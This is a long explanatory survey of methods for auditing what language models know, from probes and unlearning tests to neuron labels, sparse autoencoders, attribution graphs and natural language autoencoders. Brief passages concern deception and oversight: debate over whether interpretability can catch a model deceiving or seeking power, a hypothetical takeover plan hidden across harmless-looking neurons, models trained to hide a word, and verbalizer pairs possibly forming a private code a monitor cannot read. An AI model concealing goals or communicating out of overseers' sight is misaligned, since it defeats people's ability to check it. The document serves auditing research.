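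*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare. It proposes training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names in their normal order. The training objective also matters. In one test in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a Llama model scored 0%, while GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80%.

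The reversal curse is a model's failure to state a learned fact in the reverse direction. The original experiments did not establish whether the model also failed to store the reverse link. An auditor who asks only about a film could miss a fact that the model would readily give if asked about the film's director.

### Scoring knowledge that never comes out

A model may recognise a right answer that it can't produce. Gekhman and colleagues relied on this difference when they compared external and internal knowledge by counting how often a right answer outscored a wrong one. They scored external knowledge, the kind visible in a model's outputs, in three ways: the probability that the model would produce the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For internal knowledge, they trained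 a probe on the activations the model computes when it reads a question together with a possible answer. They kept the training questions separate from the test questions, and chose mostly ones the model could already answer so that the probe would learn what a known answer looks like.

In one example, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table leaves out the length-adjusted score, which ranked two of the eight pairs correctly.

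| Answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

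The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. Such cases made up 7.2% of questions when the definition also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%, which is stricter than the definition behind the earlier figure of 9%.

Asking the model to judge an answer was the best external method in every test, and it largely explains why the probe's advantage was smallest for Llama. An auditor without access to activations can therefore learn more by giving the model possible answers to judge than by relying on the answers it generates.

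Both methods need someone to supply the candidates. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among 1,000 answers from each model, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the right answer to the list, it rose to 32.0%. The probe gives good evidence that a model represents a fact it does not state, but only if the auditor can already name that fact. The study covered only four kinds of fact, such as spouses and book authors, used one wording of each question, and tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

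### Missing facts or failed recall

A wrong answer could mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored it but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these two causes in 13 models, including commercial ones whose weights outsiders cannot see. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight responses to each question about them.

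The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When the models could reason in writing before answering, that share fell to 11% or 12%.

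Failures were concentrated among obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% from the least-visited. It could directly recall 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. The study also examined the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but on multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models found the reverse direction harder. This suggests that models often store the reverse link but have difficulty retrieving it.

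The definitions widen the gap somewhat, since a fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as known. The researchers also inferred from the models' behaviour that a fact was stored. A passage of about 100 words might help a model guess, although they filtered out facts that seemed guessable and did not let the models reason during this test. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training, so these percentages are weak evidence about facts from obscure web pages.

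*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found something similar by giving 16 open models the first token of the right answer. On English questions with multi-token answers, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while random or incorrect first tokens did not help. Some of the gain may come from the correct token narrowing the options, rather than helping the model recall an answer it had learned.

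Some facts really are missing, especially from smaller models. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) explains part of this as a limit on memory. If a model has r bits available for each fact and each fact has K equally likely values, information theory gives the lowest possible error rate δ:

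r = log₂ K − H(δ) − δ log₂(K − 1)

Storing a birth city from a list of 200 takes 7.6 bits. If a model has only 5 bits per city, even a perfect compression method would get about 24% of the cities wrong, although the training text stated all of them. Better prompts could not recover these facts, because the information is no longer in the model. An auditor who sees only a wrong answer can't tell whether the information is missing or the model failed to retrieve it.

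### Confirming that a fact is gone

Developers sometimes retrain a model to remove private or dangerous information, which researchers call unlearning. The usual test is whether the model stops giving the information when asked, but the experiments above show that passing this test is weak evidence that the information is gone. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models that fail to recall a fact after retraining may still represent it internally.

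Another test is to retrain the model on a few of the removed facts and see whether it recovers the rest. If the facts are unrelated, such as the birthdays of different people, learning some of them can't teach the model the others, so any others that return must still have been in the weights. Researchers have often found that such facts return, which suggests that many unlearning methods keep the model from stating a fact but leave much of the stored information intact.

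If a fact comes back, the unlearning was incomplete. But the test can't confirm that a fact is gone, because a different prompt or more retraining might still recover it.

### Facts that no document states

Even if a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data and an auditor checks that data, a model may still learn a dangerous fact, because models can sometimes work out facts that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on statements about the distance between known cities and a city identified only by a code. A trained model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people there eat.

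A city can be located from its distances to three known cities. If it is 340 kilometres from London, it lies on a circle around London. If it is also 1,050 kilometres from Madrid, it must be at one of the two points where the circles cross, and a distance of 880 kilometres from Berlin shows which one is correct. The models worked out the location without seeing the distances together in a prompt or writing out any reasoning. Training had combined the distances in the weights, and the models could both use and state the result.

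No sentence in the training data reveals the city, so a search for one would find nothing. Searching for combinations of documents is impractical. A million documents contain about 500 billion pairs and 170 quadrillion groups of three, and the clues to a fact may be spread over many more than three documents.

The experiment made the task easier than ordinary training would, because the retraining data consisted of many clues to the same hidden fact. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and when the hidden pattern was complex. The finding still weakens the assurance a data audit can give. An auditor who finds no document describing a dangerous method can say that the model did not copy it from the data, but has to test the model to find out whether it worked out the method itself.

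## Attempts to label every neuron and feature

An auditor who searches for facts one at a time can check only for the facts they think of. A more ambitious plan is to label every part of a model, so that people can check the labels for anything dangerous. This works only if each part can be described in a short label, and researchers disagree about how often that is true.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

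In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400). GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's activation marked on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone. The score depended on the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

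Suppose a neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4. A description that leads GPT-4 to predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 scores 0.875, because the prediction is high on the token with the strongest activation. A description that leads GPT-4 to predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 scores 0.25, because the prediction is high only on the token with the weaker activation.

About 1.7% of the neurons had a description that scored above 0.7, which means the description explained roughly half or more of the variation in the neuron's activations. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was the most generous measure the project used.

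People did no better than GPT-4 when they tried a different model, which suggests that GPT-4's descriptions were not the only problem. Cammarata cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic had a person rate neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

### How two neurons could hold five concepts

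Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which concepts overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that together represent five concepts, including dog, apple and heart.

The two activations give the horizontal and vertical position of a point. Five arrows of length 1, one for each concept, run from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, with apple between dog and heart. When a dog appears, the network moves the point to the tip of the dog arrow. A later layer takes the dot product of the point and each concept's arrow, and in this example it counts the concept as present if the result is above 0.5.

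| Concepts present | Dog reading | Apple reading | Heart reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

When only one concept is present, the layer always identifies it correctly. When dog and heart occur together, it misses both and detects an apple. If that combination is rare, the mistake does little harm, and the network can represent three extra concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, small networks learned arrangements like this one when each concept was rare in the training data. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so any two concepts interfere much less.

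This would make neurons hard to label. Each of the two neurons takes part in several concepts, so its label would be a list of unrelated things, and no single neuron would represent "dog". However, polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition. If a network represents a dog as (1, 1) and a car as (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both, but the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere.

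### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train for this purpose. It converts an activation x into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The rebuilt version is x̂. Training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

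The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features or large values. Both are necessary, and λ sets the balance between them. In the pentagon, an SAE could rebuild the dog point as 1 times the dog arrow, or as 1.62 times the apple arrow plus 1.62 times the arrow on dog's other side. Both are exact, but the feature values add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty is lower for using the dog arrow alone. After training, another model can label each feature from the texts that activate it.

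In 2024 Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on a layer of GPT-4. These were by far the largest SAEs up to then. Some of their features represented famous landmarks or errors in computer code. If each label were 20 words long, one person would need about 24 working years to read the labels for all 34 million features, which cover only one layer.

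The dictionaries were also incomplete. Anthropic's features left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and almost two-thirds of the 34 million features never activated on a large sample of text. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from its dictionary, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

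Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name all of them when asked. An auditor who read every feature label would therefore have missed boroughs that Claude could name. Rare concepts seem to need very large dictionaries of features, and nobody knows how large a complete one would be. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

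### Plausible features in random networks

An SAE can produce convincing features even from a network that has learned nothing. Researchers trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random, and many of the features seemed to have clear meanings. The usual automated scores often failed to distinguish these features from those of trained models.

One likely reason is that text has structure, which a random network partly preserves. If the word "Paris" always produces the same pattern of activations, a feature can respond reliably to that word even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. Some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an auditor can't treat a sensible label as evidence of learned knowledge without comparing it with results from a random network.

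Labels can also make features seem more coherent than they are. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God". Such a feature might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on seemingly unrelated text. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different features. Some labels make no sense even at first glance. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, gives one feature of the open model Qwen3-32B the machine-written label "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle".

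Anthropic's interpretability researchers acknowledged in their Transformer Circuits Thread that an SAE's training loss is an imperfect guide to how useful its features are, and that the relationship may not hold for large SAEs. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda used SAE features to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes on the raw activations did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team cut back its work on SAEs.

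### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as a clear case of a network using one neuron to represent unrelated things. Some had considered whether the neuron detected a shared property, such as sleekness, but rejected the idea because other sleek things did not activate it.

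When Cammarata looked at the images again, he concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, a claim that can be tested on other images. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables too, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results support his explanation much better than the original pictures of cats and cars do, because he might have fitted the explanation to those pictures after seeing them.

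Cammarata also withdraws an example that he and Olah published in 2020. A car feature in InceptionV1 had appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

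Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who saw only the first and last stages, the neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture. A neuron in a larger model seemed to respond to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they also contained words beginning with "pr".

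He then applied this approach to language models. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign, or pole, can have its own meaning, so he counted poles instead of neurons. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He describes the audit as preliminary and the essay as a working hypothesis.

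Other researchers have also found that neurons are more useful than previously thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits built from ordinary neurons performed as well as circuits of the same size built from SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP's output from its input. Many transcoder features were effectively single neurons. The others varied across training runs with different random seeds, but captured additional concepts that people could interpret.

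### Disputes about what counts as one meaning

Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

The count depends heavily on the definition. *NeuronScope* (2026) introduces an automated system that breaks a neuron's behaviour into simple conditions and groups those with similar meanings. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the system found about five groups per neuron on average. For instance, it separated the use of words to express a cause from their use as prepositions. Cammarata might well treat those as branches of a single meaning.

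Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on judgment calls, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing and how much attention to give to weak activations. Qwen3-32B's Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly on steam engines and other voyages. He says he kept a rough figure in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. He thinks the reason several things share a neuron matters much more than the figure, and that when a neuron looks polysemantic, the observer may just not have found the right explanation yet.

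The "pr" neuron supports his point. But his standard is hard to fail, because anyone who can't find a connection can suppose that a better description exists. An auditor needs a description that predicts what the neuron will do next.

thezvi raises a separate problem, which is that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The two figures come from different models. The first counts neurons whose descriptions passed a numerical test of prediction, and the second counts poles that an investigator judged to have one main job. GPT-2 XL allows a somewhat fairer comparison, since both the 1.7% and the 70% describe its neurons. Random sampling of 500 neurons would shift the 70% by only about four percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the difference. The change in the standard and the better AI tools could each explain much of it, and no published figure separates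 their effects.

### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues published more rigorous tests in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so their results support his general approach but don't directly check the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B.

They first asked how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the experts the model had chosen and set the rest to zero. This increased the model's loss by 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strongest activations, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on them.

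They then grouped each neuron's activations by function, based on which earlier parts of the network caused them and which later parts used them. Most neurons had one function, or one far more important than the others. But they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare tornado mode. An auditor reading a one-word label would miss the tornado mode.

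Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used them in three tests:

- It judged whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that any such repair could achieve.
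- It wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive, because a vague description would be little help in writing such text. The 95% figure is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to find rare events. If the description wrongly matches 5% of ordinary passages and the neuron activates in one passage out of 1,000, the description would produce about 50 false alarms for every real case. Tigges and colleagues work for Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

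*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models as a partial check. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has so many more. An auditor therefore has to consider more neurons at once as models grow, though the post does not show, despite its title, that individual neurons are hard to understand.

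### One year of labels and a trillion pairs

A small team could feasibly read a label for every neuron in Qwen3-32B. By its usual specifications, the model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.64 million neurons in total. At 20 words each, the labels would total 33 million words, which an average adult would take about 2,300 hours to read, a little over one working year. Giving each neuron a label for each pole would double that time. Even so, reading the labels would take a tiny fraction of the time needed to read what the model stores.

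Even a complete set of good labels would leave gaps. If 2% to 4% of the poles remain unexplained, that is 65,000 to 131,000 poles. Nanda also objects that labels for single neurons do not explain what neurons do together. In the example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates along with a representation of socks, even though an auditor would consider both labels harmless.

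The 1.64 million neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs. Reading a 20-word note on each pair would take one person roughly 940,000 working years. There are about 700 quadrillion groups of three. Most of these combinations surely do nothing important, and a computer can discard many of them by checking which neurons influence each other, but an auditor can't tell in advance which ones matter. If Qwen3-32B needs the same share of its neurons for each token as the largest Gemma 3 model, it uses about 350,000 per token, and reading their labels would take one person three months.

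Some information exists only in combinations of neurons. Goodfire researchers wrote in May 2026 that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose one neuron measures the horizontal position on this circle and another the vertical position, with Monday at the far right. Tuesday is one step above Monday and Sunday is one step below. The first neuron's activation is 0.62 for both days, while the second's is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. The label "days of the week" would be correct for each neuron, but an auditor would need both values to know which day the model was representing.

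Cammarata replies that a network's size also helps, because larger models have neurons with narrower meanings, which are easier to recognise. And each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing, much as each solved word in a crossword limits the others. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out something as vague as "deception" from an unlabelled one, though he calls the strongest version of this claim highly speculative. The crossword comparison holds only if people or AI agents can check how neurons connect, which is much more work than writing labels.

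### From labels to computations

Olah warned in the Transformer Circuits Thread that labels would not be enough to understand a whole model. He described five problems that would remain after superposition was solved. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, are the best-known attempt to explain how features combine to produce an answer.

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To build one, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, so that features take the place of the original neurons. They also hold constant how much each token attends to earlier ones. Each feature's input is then the sum of contributions from earlier features and the prompt's tokens, plus an error term for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later feature.

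For the earlier question about the capital of the state where Dallas is, suppose two features feed into a third that makes the model more likely to answer "Austin". A Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5, so it contributes 2.0. A feature for capital cities has an activation of 3 and a strength of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2. If the error term adds 0.8, the total input is 4.0. The Texas feature supplies half of that, and the fifth that comes from the error term is unexplained.

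A full graph can have a very large number of these connections, so a program removes the ones with little effect on the answer. Researchers then group related features by hand and work out what each group does. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they have to test their account on the original. They switch a part off and see whether the behaviour stops. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen compares this to studying how a mouse works. Swapping the Texas features for California ones was a test of this kind.

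The method has produced some surprising discoveries. Ameisen describes evidence that models often plan several tokens ahead, although they write one at a time. But Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. If each attempt takes three hours, a satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours of work. The graphs also don't explain why the model gave attention to particular words, since the method takes that as given.

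*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with circuits made of ordinary neurons, which removes the need to train a transcoder. AI agents could also take over much of the manual work. But each graph would still describe only one prompt, so an auditor who understood why the model answered "Austin" would have to start again for a different question.

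### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Researchers were arguing about how much to expect from such methods well before Cammarata's essay. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that there was no solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power, partly because no one can catch a model "red-handed" thinking about doing so. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

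Nanda argued the same year that interpretability probably won't give high confidence that an advanced model is not deceptive. Its tools make errors and leave part of the model's activity unexplained, which could include deception. He did not think testing outputs would settle the question either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recommended combining methods that each add some confidence, and praised probes as a "really boring technique" that works.

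Nanda's team accordingly stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to problems where it could measure success on current ones (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, in which steering (adding a chosen direction to a model's activations) had worked better than more complex methods.

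Cammarata's results weaken one assumption behind this change, that neurons are too tangled to study directly. They are weaker evidence against Nanda's main argument, which is about guarantees. A good label can help an auditor find and investigate a dangerous concept, even if many other labels are wrong. But to rule out a danger, the auditor would need to know that no unexplained neuron, weak activation or combination of neurons produces it.

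### Models trained to be easier to read

Developers could train models that are easier to understand instead of building better tools for existing ones. Cammarata tried this with InceptionV1. The first researchers to study the model had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

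He also trained versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things the most, so this is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1. But InceptionV1 only classifies images, and a model that has to store millions of facts about the world may be more likely to run short of neurons.

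In 2025, OpenAI took the more drastic approach of forcing nearly all the weights in small language models to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were much smaller than in ordinary models. In one task, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the researchers could follow the whole computation through a handful of parts. These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

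Making some neurons easier to interpret can make other features harder to find. In 2022 Anthropic changed how neurons in a language model compute their activations, and the share of neurons that people found interpretable rose from 35% to 60%. The researchers also found signs that the new design hid some other features. An auditor who only counted interpretable neurons would have recorded an improvement and missed any features that had become harder to find.

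## Tools that describe a model's internal state in words

Neuron labels give an auditor a long list for every token, which someone still has to interpret as a whole. Researchers can instead train a language model, called an activation verbalizer, to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. Anyone can read the descriptions, but a fluent description can be false, and an auditor often has nothing to check it against.

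### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles from copies of the models they wanted to study. An auditor runs the target model on a text and records its activations at one or more tokens. The oracle then receives a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, a program adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

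h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

An untrained copy does little better than chance at this, so Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about an instruction that only the target model had seen, such as an order to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. Training took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion, which is little by the standards of the field.

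An oracle can give the right answer without reading the target model's knowledge. For example, if the target has just read the word "Texas", the oracle might recover that word from the activation and supply "Austin" from its own weights, even if the target never retrieved the capital. Millicent Li and colleagues raised this concern in 2025 and tested it by training target models on facts about invented people, then giving the targets only a person's name. The verbalizers they tried did barely better than chance at stating the facts.

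Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people, each with six details such as a favourite food. The oracles came from the original models, which had never learned these details. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore recovered some of the targets' knowledge but missed most of it. This may be partly because the targets did not represent the facts very firmly. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but fell to near chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

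Oracles also usually guess when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10%. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, if an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains.

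### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA needs no question. It also avoids a basic problem in training verbalizers, which is that nobody knows what most activations mean and so nobody can write correct descriptions to train on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it:

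1. They run the target model on a text and record the activation h at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers, ĥ.
4. The error is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖h − ĥ‖².

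They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average, regardless of the description, scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has not been trained on activations in place of words. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. For each text, Claude Opus 4.5 writes a short account of what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer is trained to produce the account from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the account. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 or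 0.4. It also trains the verbalizer on Claude's assumptions about what goes on inside a model, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, training continues with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start style, since the reconstruction score does not require readable English. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while their scores went up.

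The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 36 hours on 16 processors, or nearly 600 processor-hours. This was over six times what Karvonen and colleagues used to train an oracle for a much larger model.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry meaning

Two models that train together could develop a private code, in which ordinary-looking words stand for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an outside model reword descriptions from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical rewording moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description of a different conversation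 did. But about one rewording in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and a person reading the text could not tell which ones would. The two models therefore rely mostly on the plain meaning of the descriptions, with exceptions that nobody can yet predict.

Editing a description can also change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the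 time, and some of the lines were odd. Still, the result is good evidence that the word in the description corresponded to something the model was using.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested verbalizers on activations made by adding and subtracting other activations. If Paris minus France plus Italy gives an activation that represents Rome, a verbalizer should name Rome. Across about 30,000 combinations and four open models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word when the researchers took the activations at the words themselves. The descriptions almost never named the subtracted word. The verbalizers were trained only on ordinary activations, so this suggests that they respond fairly systematically to the content of the activations.

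These tools' descriptions can also include information that isn't in the prompt. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the same text to models that had each been trained to hide a different word. The descriptions of each model contained its own hidden word far more often than the other models' words.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

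The training score rewards a description for identifying an activation, but an auditor wants to know what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description with two claims: that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, the description could score just as well with a false second claim, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class. Swapping the Texas features for California ones tested what the features do, which reconstruction does not.

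Descriptions that copy the text can also score highly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens the target model had read, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA designed to read 12 activations at once reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted 11 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with about 3 for an ordinary NLA. A tool can therefore earn much of the score without adding anything to the transcript. Their tests did not find that quoting made the tool less useful, but they do show that FVE is a poor measure of insight.

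Denamganaï tested how well reconstruction separates true claims from false ones. He took descriptions of activations from 40 conversations and compared each with eight descriptions of other conversations. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor's output was closer to the real activation when it was given the right description. He then had a model rewrite each description to change one claim, such as changing the user's question about trademark compliance to one about copyright compliance. The original description produced a closer match than the altered version only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result could be chance.

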